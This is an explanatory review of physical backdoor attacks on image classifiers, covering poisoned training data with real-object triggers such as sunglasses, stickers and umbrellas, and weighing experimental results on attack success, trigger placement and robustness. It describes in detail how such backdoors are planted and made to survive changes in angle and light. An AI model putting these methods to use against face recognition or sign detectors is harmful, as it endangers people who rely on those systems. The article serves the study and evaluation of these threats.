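# Are physical backdoor attacks a practical threat to safety-critical image classification?

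## What is a physical backdoor attack, and what would make it a practical threat?

In a backdoor attack on an image classifier, an attacker tampers with training so that the classifier learns, besides its proper task, to give an answer the attacker has chosen (the target label) when a certain pattern (the trigger) appears in a picture. On pictures without the trigger, the classifier works about as well as its owner expects, so an ordinary accuracy test tends not to reveal the backdoor. In a physical backdoor attack, the trigger is a real object, such as a sticker or a pair of sunglasses, that the camera records as part of the scene.

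Two papers described backdoor attacks on image recognition in 2017. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a street-sign recogniser to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs whenever they carried a small yellow square. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues described a workplace that admits staff by face recognition, where an intruder could pass for an employee with access to most rooms by wearing a particular pair of reading glasses. Researchers have since disagreed about how feasible such attacks are against systems in actual use.

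### How a classifier learns a second rule

An image classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, written together as $\theta$. It takes in the pixels of an image and returns a score for each possible label, and the label with the highest score is its answer. Nobody writes a rule for recognising stop signs into it. Developers collect images that already have labels, and a training procedure adjusts $\theta$ until the answers agree with the labels as closely as it can manage. A loss function $\ell$ measures the disagreement: it is small when the classifier gives the labelled answer a high score and large when it does not. For $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, training looks for the parameters that make the total loss smallest:

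$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Now suppose that an attacker slips in $m$ further pictures. Each shows a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it, and each has the label "speed limit". These are poisoned examples. The training procedure treats them like any others, so the objective becomes a sum of two parts, which Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, call the clean loss and the attack loss:

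$$\min_{\theta} \; \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i)}_{\text{clean loss}} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\theta, x'_j, y_t)}_{\text{attack loss}}$$

Here $x'_j$ is a poisoned picture and $y_t$ is the target label. If the parameters made the classifier label every red octagon a stop sign, with or without a note, the first sum would be small and the second large. Labeling every octagon a speed limit would have the reverse effect. The total is lowest when the classifier uses the note to tell the two groups apart, labeling an octagon alone "stop" and an octagon with a note "speed limit". A large network has enough capacity to learn both rules. The poisoned pictures also need to differ in other respects, such as street, light and distance. If they all came from one street corner, the classifier might learn to associate the "speed limit" label with the corner instead of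 the note.

Gu and colleagues looked for signs of this inside their models. In a simple model that recognises handwritten digits, they found first-layer filters that responded to the trigger and apparently to little else. The street-sign model had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer (the last stage that extracts visual features) became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

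Three quantities describe how well such an attack works. The injection rate is the poisoned share of the training set, $m/(n+m)$ for $m$ poisoned and $n$ clean images, so 100 poisoned images among 900 clean ones make a rate of 10%. The attack success rate is the share of test images containing the trigger that the model assigns to the target label; Chen and colleagues give anything above 90% as an example of a high rate. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on images without the trigger. An attacker needs both a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy. If the target label were "speed limit", a model that labeled every image "speed limit" would have a perfect attack success rate, but its owner would discard it. Some successes also occur by chance, since a ten-label model with no backdoor would assign about 10% of images to the target label, averaged over possible targets.

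### The stop sign with the yellow note

Much of the later argument relies on the stop-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues. They used 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three groups: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Their model was an object detector, which both locates and classifies the objects in an image. They digitally pasted a trigger onto signs in the training images. It was about the size of a sticky note and scaled to the size of the sign, though they could not match the sign's angle. One version used a yellow square, and two others used small pictures of a bomb and a flower. They labelled the altered stop signs "speed limit" and trained the detector on both altered and unaltered images.

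| Model | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stop signs with trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

With the yellow square as the trigger, overall clean accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points, and a buyer who checked only that number would have accepted the model. Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs fell further, by more than 5 points with the yellow square and by 12 with the bomb. A buyer who had a backdoor-free model and compared the two on each type of sign might have become suspicious.

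In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues trained another model to give a random wrong label to any sign with the yellow square. This model classified 1.3% of such signs correctly. A model trained without the backdoor classified 82.0% of them correctly, compared with 90.0% of signs without the square. The square therefore lowers accuracy a little by itself, and the backdoor training accounts for nearly all the rest of the drop.

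All these percentages come from test images with the trigger pasted in. To test a physical trigger, the researchers put an ordinary yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. This shows that a real object can trigger the backdoor, but the evidence is one photograph that the researchers chose to report, with no series at different distances or in different weather. The 95% is the model's confidence in that single answer, not the attack's success rate.

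### Physical triggers, digital triggers and evasion attacks

The difference between the pasted square and the photographed note matters because they require different kinds of access. A digital trigger is a pattern that someone adds to the image file after the camera has taken the picture. To use one against a working system, an attacker needs access to the image somewhere between the camera and the model. Wenger and colleagues call this a "rather strong assumption". *CIS-BA* (2025), a paper on attacks against object detectors, also gives the need for image editing as a reason why digital triggers matter less in the real world. An intruder who can edit the frames from a door camera could probably replace them with a recording of someone else, and would have little use for a backdoor.

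A physical trigger only has to be in the scene, so the attacker can wear it, carry it or stick it on something. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, mentions triggers as varied as T-shirts, sticky notes, cargo bags and exercise balls. For face recognition, *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) argues that attackers would have to pick something innocuous like sunglasses or a hat, because the small white squares and faint noise used in many laboratory attacks are nearly impossible to reproduce on a person without looking odd. An attack is physical if the trigger is physically present when the model is in use, even if the poisoned training pictures were edited, as they were for the stop sign.

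Physical backdoor attacks and physical evasion attacks can both involve unusual objects on signs and faces, but an evasion attack doesn't interfere with training. The attacker works out an input that a normally trained model gets wrong, then presents it at the time of use. Examples in a guide to attacks on machine learning by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), include printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that mislead a road-sign classifier. The attacker has to compute those patterns, and the model's existing weaknesses limit what they can look like. In a backdoor attack, the attacker creates the weakness and so can choose the object. Gu and colleagues counted this as an advantage because a freely chosen trigger could be less noticeable than a computed sticker.

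The price is access to training. By NIST's account, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. For a physical trigger the second requirement is cheap, since it comes down to turning up with the object. Nearly all the difficulty sits in the first. (NIST also notes that an attacker may get a backdoor in by altering the training code, which matters mainly when the owner has handed training over to somebody else.)

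### The claim and the objection

After tests with photographs of ten volunteers wearing everyday objects, Wenger and colleagues concluded that physical backdoor attacks pose a "serious real-world threat to critical classification tasks". They assumed that the attacker could add a limited number of mislabelled pictures to the training data but had no further control over training, and they described this assumption as common and realistic.

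Backdoor studies commonly assume that an attacker can tamper with the training data. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) checked whether such assumptions are realistic by asking 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders can actually access. They concluded that "research is often too generous with the attacker", and that backdoor studies in particular assume control over impractically large shares of the training data. If an attacker can alter only 1% of a company's data, an attack that needs 10% is of no use there, however well it performs in the laboratory. But they also found that the assumptions behind all six types of attack they studied, including backdoors, hold for some systems in practice.

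The disagreement is therefore about how much access an attack needs and who has it. Published experiments differ widely on how much of the training data an attacker needs to control. Chen and colleagues needed a few dozen pictures in a very large training set, while Wenger and colleagues found that an attack needed 15 to 25% of a much smaller one. The objection is strongest when the attacker is an outsider, but Chen and colleagues assumed an insider on the team that collects the data. In *BadNets*, the attacker is the supplier, either a company that the owner pays to train the model or the publisher of a pre-trained model (one that others download and adapt to their own task). Such a supplier already has all the access it needs, although the owner would know who was responsible.

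Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure could kill or seriously injure people, or severely damage property or the environment. A sign recogniser qualifies if a car brakes, or fails to brake, on its output. The European Union's AI Act now has similarly narrow wording for "safety components". Under a 2026 amendment, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the test is whether the system is meant to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety. Backdoor researchers use "safety-critical" more loosely, and the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* includes face recognition. A face recogniser on an office door is more precisely security-critical, because its failure lets in the wrong person, who may or may not hurt anyone. The claim that physical backdoors are a serious threat covers both kinds of system, and most of the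 evidence for it comes from face recognition, so "safety-critical" has to include access control and surveillance as well as vehicles, even though the harm from one successful attack differs greatly between them.

### What a practical threat would require

For a physical backdoor attack to be a practical threat to such a system, and not only a laboratory result, five things have to be true of it:

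1. The object works as a trigger. The model must give the target label when the camera sees the real thing, and its clean accuracy must stay high enough for the owner to put it into service.
2. It works in uncontrolled conditions, and seldom by accident. Distance, angle and light will vary, and the attacker controls few of them. *DETOUR* (2026), which uses a mug as the trigger for object detectors, aims for a backdoor that works wherever in the image the mug appears and at different sizes and fields of view. Accidental activation is the opposite failure, in which the backdoor fires because someone uninvolved is wearing or carrying something similar. Wenger and colleagues regard this as a weakness peculiar to physical triggers, and one that could lead the owner to discover the backdoor.
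3. The attacker can get the backdoor into the model, through the training data, the training process or a pre-trained model.
4. The backdoor escapes whatever checks the owner makes, from a person glancing through the training pictures to software built to find backdoors.
5. The attack beats simpler ones. Grosse and colleagues point out that attackers weigh costs against benefits like everybody else. Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can also steal the sign.

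The same attack has to meet all five conditions at once, which is hard because progress on one can make another harder to meet. Adding poisoned examples tends to raise the attack success rate, but NIST notes that methods for cleaning training data work better when the poisoned share is large. An unusual object will rarely set off the backdoor by accident, but a guard is more likely to remember it. *BadNets* met the first condition in a single photograph of a stop sign and did not test the second. It assumed the third by making the attacker the trainer, and the toughest check it used for the fourth was an accuracy test.

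How reliable an attack must be to pose a practical threat also depends on the attacker's goal. An intruder at an unattended door can choose the time, stand at the right distance and try again after a failure. If each try worked half the time and the tries were independent (they probably would not be), at least one of three would succeed about 88% of the time. Someone who sticks a note on a road sign cannot control which car passes, its speed or the sun's position, and the car's camera will take many pictures of the sign as it approaches. A success rate measured on single photographs could overstate or understate how well that attack works, depending on how the car combines the pictures.

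## Can everyday objects work as triggers in face recognition?

One photograph of a stop sign showed that a real object can trigger a backdoor, but not how often this works or with which objects. Most of the evidence on both questions comes from face recognition, where Chen and colleagues ran a small first trial in 2017.

### Real glasses on five people

Most of the experiments used edited images. The researchers took some faces from a public collection of about 600,000 YouTube video stills showing 1,283 people, pasted a picture of glasses onto them and labelled them with the target's name. With 57 of these poisoned examples in the training data, the model gave the target label to around 90% of test faces that had the same glasses pasted on.

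To test whether real glasses would do the same, the researchers photographed five friends from five angles in black sunglasses and again in red-framed reading glasses, for a total of 50 photographs. For each pair of glasses, they left out one friend at a time and poisoned the training data with the 20 photographs of the other four, plus up to 180 YouTube faces with a faint image of the glasses blended in. They then tested the model on the five photographs of the friend they had left out, whose face was not in the training data. An attempt counted as a success only if the model gave the target label a probability above 85%.

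With the sunglasses, two of the five friends passed for the target in all five photographs once the training data contained 40 poisoned examples. The other three never reached 100%, even with 200. The reading glasses worked less well. With 80 poisoned examples, Chen and colleagues could report only that every friend succeeded in at least one of five photographs. Success also depended on the model. One friend in the reading glasses fell short of 100% with 200 poisoned examples on DeepID, which the researchers trained from scratch, but reached 100% with only 20 on VGG-Face, which other researchers had already trained on 2.6 million pictures of celebrities.

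Chen and colleagues considered this a severe threat because every wearer had at least one angle that worked, and an intruder at an unattended door can keep trying. But five photographs per person is a very small sample. The success rate can only change in steps of 20 percentage points, and one chance success is enough for a wearer who otherwise always fails to be counted as having an angle that works.

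The trial also provided early evidence that some objects work better than others. When the researchers blended glasses faintly into the training pictures, 57 examples with purple sunglasses gave a success rate above 90% on edited test images, compared with 7% for the same number with large black-framed reading glasses. They suggested that sunglasses change a larger area around the eyes, making it easier for the model to connect them with the target label.

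### Ten volunteers and seven objects

Wenger and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale in a paper published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021. They recruited six women and four other volunteers; six of the ten were white, three Asian and one Black. They took 3,205 photographs with a phone camera, indoors and outdoors and against different backgrounds. The volunteers wore no trigger in 535 of the photographs and one of seven objects in the other 2,670: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, a temporary tattoo in outline, a filled-in tattoo, white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings.

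The dataset was far too small to train a face recogniser from scratch, so the researchers started from models pre-trained on large public sets of faces. These used three architectures (network designs), VGG16, DenseNet and ResNet50. The researchers replaced each model's last layer with one that had ten outputs, one for each volunteer, and fine-tuned only the last two layers. They also added flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the photographs to the training set. Without a backdoor, the models correctly identified 99 to 100% of the clean test photographs.

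The poisoned examples were photographs of volunteers wearing one of the objects. The researchers made each of the ten volunteers the target in turn and averaged the results, in case some people were easier to impersonate than others.

Their main results use an injection rate of 25%, which sounds enormous but amounts to few photographs. The researchers kept a fifth of the 535 clean photographs for testing, which left 428 for training. The number of poisoned photographs $m$ then follows from

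$$\frac{m}{428 + m} = 0.25, \qquad m \approx 143$$

Taking 143 photographs is not much work, and in a separate test pasted-in pictures of the objects could replace real photographs. But each volunteer had only about 43 clean training photographs on average, so the poisoned pictures under the target's name outnumbered the clean ones by more than three to one. Anyone who looked through the pictures under that name would have seen that most showed other people wearing the same sunglasses.

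The table gives the attack success rate for each object and architecture, with clean accuracy beside it.

| Trigger | VGG16: success | VGG16: clean accuracy | DenseNet: success | DenseNet: clean accuracy | ResNet50: success | ResNet50: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 10% | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% | 99% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Bandana | 98% | 100% | 98% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
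| Dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% | 92% | 99% | 90% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% | 93% | 99% | 90% |
| White tape | 98% | 98% | 81% | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| Earrings | 69% | 92% | 85% | 63% | 58% | 89% |

Most of the objects worked very well. On VGG16, the success rate for every object except the earrings rose quickly with the injection rate and then levelled off at 98% or more. For comparison, a square of pixels pasted into the image reached 91%, 98% and 100% on the three architectures, so an attacker lost little or nothing by using sunglasses or a bandana instead.

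The paper's summary slightly overstates its results. It reports a success rate above 90% for every trigger except the earrings. This holds for 17 of the 18 combinations of the other six objects with the three architectures; the exception is white tape on DenseNet, at 81%. The summary also describes the effect on clean accuracy as negligible, which is true for VGG16 and for the sunglasses. But in eight of the 18 combinations, clean accuracy fell to between 90 and 94%, from 99 or 100% without a backdoor. At an office door, a system that almost never misidentified staff would now do so up to one time in ten. An owner who had tested a clean version of the model would probably notice.

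Sunglasses were the most effective trigger, because they were the only object that combined a success rate of at least 94% with almost no loss of clean accuracy on all three architectures.

The set-up slightly favoured the attack, because Wenger and colleagues chose the learning rate (how far training adjusts the parameters at each step) by looking for values that worked consistently across the triggers. An attacker who can only add pictures has to accept whatever rate the model's owner picks. This is probably a minor problem, since the researchers also found that the backdoor worked over a range of learning rates, including those the owner would need for good clean accuracy.

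### Why earrings failed

Earrings worked poorly as triggers on every architecture, and adding more poisoned photographs had limited benefit. On VGG16, their success rate reached 80% at an injection rate of 40%, or about 285 poisoned photographs, but by then clean accuracy had fallen to 75%.

The researchers considered three possible reasons: the earrings' size, appearance and position. Size was unlikely, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well. To examine position, they produced class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a model's output. Even for a model with an earring backdoor, the maps highlighted facial features whether or not the person wore earrings, which hang at the edge of the region the model uses.

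They then used image editing to place the earring at different angles and distances from the centre of the face, and trained three new models for each position. The success rate fell as the earring moved outwards. In a second test, they put the earring in the middle of the face, moved the sunglasses and the bandana to the neck, and trained models on each arrangement.

| Trigger | Architecture | On the face: success | On the face: clean accuracy | Off the face: success | Off the face: clean accuracy |
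|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | VGG16 | 99% | 100% | 69% | 91% |
| Earrings | ResNet50 | 98% | 85% | 58% | 88% |
| Earrings | DenseNet | 100% | 93% | 86% | 63% |
| Bandana | VGG16 | 98% | 100% | 72% | 93% |
| Bandana | ResNet50 | 99% | 100% | 88% | 66% |
| Bandana | DenseNet | 98% | 94% | 95% | 64% |
| Sunglasses | VGG16 | 99% | 100% | 81% | 90% |
| Sunglasses | ResNet50 | 100% | 100% | 73% | 78% |
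| Sunglasses | DenseNet | 95% | 98% | 100% | 82% |

On VGG16, an earring in the middle of the face is as effective a trigger as sunglasses, and sunglasses at the neck are much less effective than sunglasses over the eyes. So the problem with the earring was its position, not its appearance.

Wenger and colleagues conclude that triggers off the face perform poorly whatever the object. On DenseNet, however, sunglasses at the neck had a success rate of 100%, higher than on the face. The trigger worked, but clean accuracy fell from 98% to 82%, so the attack would still fail because the owner would reject the model.

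The researchers attribute the lost accuracy to the way the model fits the poisoned labels. The 143 poisoned photographs show assorted people, all labeled with the target's name. If the model makes little use of the earring, it has to rely on something else in those faces, such as the features of particular volunteers. It then also applies the target's name to clean photographs with those features. The breakdown of the errors supports this explanation, since the models tended to misidentify clean photographs as the target in particular.

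This also means that the earrings' success rates overstate how well they work as triggers. A model that tends to label any face as the target will also do so for faces with earrings. This probably explains some of the 85% success rate on DenseNet, which misidentified more than a third of clean photographs.

Another reason position matters so much here may be that the poisoned photographs could change only the last two layers of each network. The earlier layers had learned from clean pictures which parts of an image help to tell people apart, and they stayed fixed, so a trigger had to be something they already passed on to the last two. Objects at the edge of the picture might work better if the whole network were trained on poisoned data, but the study did not test this.

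### Poorer images, video and a sticker

A door camera may take worse pictures than a researcher's phone. To simulate this, Wenger and colleagues degraded the test photographs but not the training data. They blurred the photographs, as an unfocused lens or a moving person would, compressed them, as a system might to save bandwidth, and added random noise like that from image sensors. They increased each effect step by step and tested all the objects except the earrings.

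The attack's success rate stayed high with the two largest objects, the sunglasses and the bandana, even where clean accuracy had visibly dropped. With some of the smaller objects, success and clean accuracy declined together. In both cases, a picture bad enough to stop the attack would usually also stop the system from recognising its own staff, so an owner cannot count on a poor camera for protection. However, these defects were simulated, added one at a time to good photographs, and did not include a face turned away from the lens or half in shadow.

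In a small trial closer to real use, the researchers filmed some of the volunteers wearing the bandana in a setting absent from the training data, then cropped the faces from the footage with standard software. The model gave the target label to 95% of these face images. The researchers do not report how many people or images the trial included, so the figure mainly shows that the backdoor still worked with a different phone and background.

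The researchers also tested object recognition by training a VGG16 model to distinguish nine kinds of everyday object, including backpacks, mugs, laptops and running shoes, with a yellow smiley sticker as the trigger. Success rate and clean accuracy both settled at around 90% once the injection rate was above 5%. They call this initial evidence that physical backdoors work beyond faces, but "limited in scale and diversity".

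A more specific problem is that the clean and poisoned images came from different sources. The clean images, 120 of each kind, came from ImageNet, a large public collection. The images with the sticker, 40 of each kind, showed objects in the researchers' own surroundings, so they probably shared similar rooms, lighting and cameras. As with stop signs that all come from one street corner, the model could have learned the background instead of the sticker and scored just as well. A test on the same objects without the sticker would have shown which it learned, but the researchers describe none. The face experiments don't have this weakness, because the clean photographs and those with triggers show the same people and come from the same sort of photo sessions.

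### Does it hold beyond ten volunteers?

The experiments on faces are good evidence that a model can learn a rule about a real object and apply it to new photographs. It is much less certain how far the success rates carry over to other people and systems.

One reason is that the same volunteers appear in both the poisoned photographs and the test photographs. The researchers drew the poisoned photographs at random from the pictures of people wearing an object and tested on the rest. A model tested on a volunteer in sunglasses had therefore usually seen the same volunteer in the same sunglasses during training, labelled with the target's name. Chen and colleagues had used a harder test, leaving the wearer out of the poisoned photographs, and their results were less consistent. The easier test is fair for an attacker who plans to wear the object himself, since he can put his own pictures among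 the poisoned examples. It provides little evidence about whether the sunglasses would work for someone he lent them to.

All the wearers were also people the model had been trained to recognize. It had to match each face to one of ten names and could not label anyone "unknown", which is the result one would want for an intruder. The small number of names may matter less, because the sunglasses and the bandana still worked more than 95% of the time in a further test with up to 500 identities.

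Averages can also hide differences between wearers. Wenger and colleagues report how much the results varied with the choice of target, but not with the choice of wearer. An average of 98% leaves little room for such differences. If all ten volunteers contributed the same number of test photographs, nobody can have had a success rate below 80%. At 81%, the figure for white tape on DenseNet, the attack could have failed every time for one volunteer and nine times out of ten for another. An attacker needs the trigger to work on his own face, and he can't tell from the average whether it would.

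Xue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, objected that the wearers in the portraits faced the camera at a suitable distance, and that the test photographs were extremely similar to the poisoned ones. This is a little harsh, given the variety of backgrounds and the video trial, but they are right that the volunteers were cooperating, since everyone in the dataset knew they were being photographed and why.

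Xue and colleagues also ran their own attack, which provides some independent support. They trained VGG-Face to recognise 100 people from the YouTube collection that Chen and colleagues had used, with 100 clean training images per person. They poisoned 0.5% of the training data, using about 50 photographs of people wearing accessories. In easy conditions the success rate was as high as 100%. But to get this figure they altered the poisoned pictures afresh in every round of training, which an attacker who can only contribute data cannot do, and the attack did worse without this step.

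No other group seems to have repeated Wenger and colleagues' experiment with the same design. One obstacle is that the photographs show identifiable people, so the researchers kept them on a secure server for their own use, and anyone who wants to check the results has to find new volunteers. Later work has also moved on to other tasks. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes attacks on lane detection that use traffic cones as triggers, and attacks on object detectors that use shop-bought T-shirts. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* studies how to find the trigger in a face recogniser with a backdoor for objects such as green sunglasses or a red hat.

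The study closest to a replication is *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), which followed the design of the earlier dataset and collected 21,238 photographs of ten new volunteers with seven objects. Its attack was different and more difficult. The poisoned examples were correctly labelled photographs of the target with small changes to the pixels, and the object never appeared in them. The attack also had a narrower aim, which was to have one particular volunteer recognised as one other when wearing the object. Low success rates in this study therefore don't contradict the earlier results. The comparison between objects is more informative, and the table shows it for two pairs of volunteers, using the most effective version of the attack and fairly faint pixel changes.

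| Trigger | Volunteer 7 passing for volunteer 3 | Volunteer 9 passing for volunteer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Earrings | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Headband | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Sticker | 0.0% | 65.1% |
| Hat | 62.8% | 19.7% |
| Sunglasses | 46.6% | 25.3% |
| Fake beard | 71.1% | 97.8% |
| Face mask | 93.7% | 58.5% |

Earrings again did poorly, this time with different people, different photographs and a different method, which is the best independent support for Wenger and colleagues' finding. Sunglasses look mediocre here, but with stronger pixel changes they reached 98 to 100% in all five pairs that Dao and colleagues tried. The new finding is that success depends heavily on the two people involved. The same sticker failed completely for one pair and worked about two times in three for the other. A hat, which sits off the face, did better than sunglasses for one of the pairs, so distance from the centre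 of the face can't fully explain which objects work. Some of the variation is noise, since the researchers warn that the success rate can change dramatically when they retrain the same model from a different random starting point.

They propose two reasons for the rest. The first is that an object works better if it hides the features the model uses to recognise the wearer. In one comparison, a model without a backdoor relied on the area around the eyes to identify one volunteer and on the right cheek to identify another. Sunglasses covered the eye area but not the cheek, and after poisoning, the success rate was 99% for the first volunteer and 87% for the second.

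An object also works better if it resembles something the target already wears. One volunteer wore black-framed glasses in most of his photographs. A model trained only on clean data misidentified another volunteer in sunglasses as him in 26% of pictures. Adding just 12 correctly labelled photographs of the first volunteer in the sunglasses to the training data raised this to 75%. Such differences might also explain why two of the five friends in the 2017 trial succeeded every time and the others did not. An attacker who knows both faces and can experiment on a similar model could choose an object to suit them, but one who has to guess might choose an object that never works, such as the sticker.

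## Does the trigger fire when position, distance and light change, and only when intended?

If the trigger always appears in the same spot, at the same size and in the same light in the poisoned examples, the model can learn those conditions as part of the trigger. Nothing in training rewards it for responding to the same object somewhere else.

### When the trigger moves

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, measured how sensitive a backdoor can be to changes in its trigger's position and brightness. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Their trigger was a black and grey square of three by three pixels, always in the same corner. The attack success rate was 100% with the square in its usual corner, but fell below 50% when the square was moved by two or three pixels. Darkening the grey pixels also lowered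 the rate sharply, while brightening them had little effect.

A shift of two or three pixels is most or all of the square's width. On a face picture 224 pixels wide, the size Wenger and colleagues used, the same fraction of the image's width would be 14 to 21 pixels. Someone who wears a sticker a little higher than in the training photographs, or turns their head, could easily shift it that far.

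Li and colleagues turned this weakness into a defence. Before classifying a picture, their system shrinks it by four pixels and pads it back to full size, placing it at random inside the border. This cut the attack success rate from 100% to under 2% on both network designs they tried, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points on one and 4.3 on the other. Flipping each picture left to right also worked and lowered clean accuracy by less than a point, but it failed against an attack whose symmetrical trigger looked the same after the flip.

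An attacker can respond by varying the trigger during training. The researchers randomly flipped, shrank and padded each poisoned image every time the model trained on it, and the attack's success rate returned to 100% under both defences. Two other attacks strengthened the same way reached 86 to 100%. The test favoured the attacker, because the model had trained on the same kinds of change that the defences then made.

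Their physical evidence is thin. They printed a few CIFAR-10 images with the trigger square already in them and photographed the prints from near and far. The strengthened model assigned the target label to every photograph they show, while the attack failed on the ordinary model. They give no success rate. The trigger and the background also move together in a print, unlike glasses on a face.

The method also assumes that the attacker controls training. An attacker who can only contribute pictures could still photograph the object from many angles and distances. The model's owner may even help by rotating and shifting the training pictures, a routine way to improve accuracy. Wenger and colleagues did this to their training pictures, including the poisoned ones, which may partly explain why their triggers still worked against new backgrounds.

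Other models tolerate more movement than the CIFAR-10 ones. In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) tested a published face recogniser that covers 2,622 people and has a backdoor triggered by a square pattern. They moved, rotated, resized, recoloured and partly covered the square before adding it to test pictures. Moving or covering it reduced the attack's success most, and shrinking it did more harm than enlarging it. But changes too small for a person to see never brought the success rate below 50%, from 89% with the unaltered square.

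They also had eight volunteers hold a printed copy of the square next to their faces in front of a webcam. The success rates were similar to those for edited pictures with the square in the same positions, although the model's confidence was generally lower. This is a better physical test than photographing prints, because the trigger was a separate object in a live scene. It was still an easy test, because a frame on the screen showed the volunteers where to hold the square, and the pattern had been calculated to suit the network, which nobody can do for a shop-bought pair of glasses.

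Results for other kinds of model are closer to those on CIFAR-10. *DETOUR* reports that when an object detector had been trained with a small patch always in the top left corner, the patch had an average success rate of about 4% over 144 positions across the picture. *BadCLIP++* (2026), which studies models that learn to match pictures with text, reports that in tests with photographed stickers the original BadNets attack became much weaker when the sticker was at an angle or the target was off centre. So a backdoor trained without moving the trigger may tolerate some movement or almost none, and the attacker would have to test this on a similar model.

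### Faces in difficult conditions

Xue and colleagues applied the same method to face recognition, calling it "physical transformations for backdoors" (PTB). In each round of training, each poisoned photograph had a 50% chance of being altered. The researchers scaled the altered photographs to between 0.8 and 1.2 times their original size, turned them by up to 90° sideways or up and down, tilted them, changed their brightness and added noise. These changes simulate distance, viewing angle, head tilt, lighting and camera imperfections.

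They then photographed an attacker wearing a black square 6 cm across, a black triangle or a pair of black-framed glasses. The "simple" scene had no interference, while the "complex" scene combined difficult distance, angle and light. They took 20 photographs per setting and repeated the attack for five targets. The table gives the average attack success rates.

| Trigger | Simple scene, without PTB | Simple scene, with PTB | Complex scene, without PTB | Complex scene, with PTB |
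|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on forehead | 91% | 99% | 5% | 78% |
| Square on chin | 87% | 97% | 10% | 75% |
| Triangle | 96% | 97% | 11% | 82% |
| Glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% | 79% |

Without PTB, attacks that worked nine times out of ten in good conditions almost stopped working in bad ones. *PTB* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the study, found much the same on a second collection of faces, where success rates in the complex scene were 13 to 21% without the method and 78 to 86% with it. Adding more poisoned photographs did not make up for the lack of variety. For one target, 50 poisoned photographs gave a success rate of 15% in the complex scene without PTB and 90% with it, and the rate without PTB was still low with 100 photographs.

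The researchers do not separate distance, angle and lighting in these results, so the results can't show whether a trigger works at three metres but fails when the wearer looks away. They also don't report how well the model recognised ordinary faces in the complex scene. If it also failed on those, part of the drop is not due to the trigger.

The simple scene is probably the relevant one for an intruder at a door, and ordinary training already gave 87 to 96% there. The complex scene is more like a surveillance camera filming people as they walk past. The difference between 9% and 79% in that scene could decide whether the attack is worth trying, and only an attacker who controls training can be confident of getting the higher figure.

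### Real triggers on video

The most detailed recent measurements come from *CIS-BA*, where the trigger is an arrangement of two objects, an umbrella over a person. An object detector with this backdoor labels the person a stop sign or, in a second version, fails to detect the person. The researchers filmed six test videos at distances from 1 to 17 metres, in light ranging from indoor lamps to strong sun. In one video, the person turned all the way round. The success rate in each video was between 95.7 and 100% for both versions of the attack on two detectors.

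These figures are far better than those for a black square on a forehead, and the researchers attribute this to the trigger, which is the position of an umbrella relative to the person under it. Light and viewing angle alter that position much less than they alter an object's colours and outline. Another likely reason is that the 1,779 poisoned pictures came from a large public collection of everyday scenes, so they would have shown many people and umbrellas in varied conditions. Xue and colleagues had to simulate that variety.

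The six videos contain 5,880 frames, but at 60 frames per second that is only 98 seconds of film. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the sample is effectively smaller than 5,880, and the success rate per frame may differ from the chance that an attack succeeds.

### How the system combines frames

Suppose that a trigger works in 70% of frames and that each frame is an independent try. If the system acts as soon as one frame out of ten gives the target label, the attack is almost certain to succeed:

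$$1 - 0.3^{10} \approx 0.99999$$

If the system acts only when five frames in a row agree, the chance for any given five is much lower:

$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17$$

Both cases use the same trigger and differ only in the system's decision rule. The table adds a majority rule and two other success rates, one close to that of the complex scene without PTB and the other close to that of the worst umbrella video.

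| The system acts if the target label appears in | 10% per frame | 70% per frame | 95% per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one of ten frames | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| at least six of ten frames | 0.01% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| all of five frames | 0.001% | 17% | 77% |

Even a poor trigger would usually pass the first rule, and a very good one would fail the last rule almost a quarter of the time.

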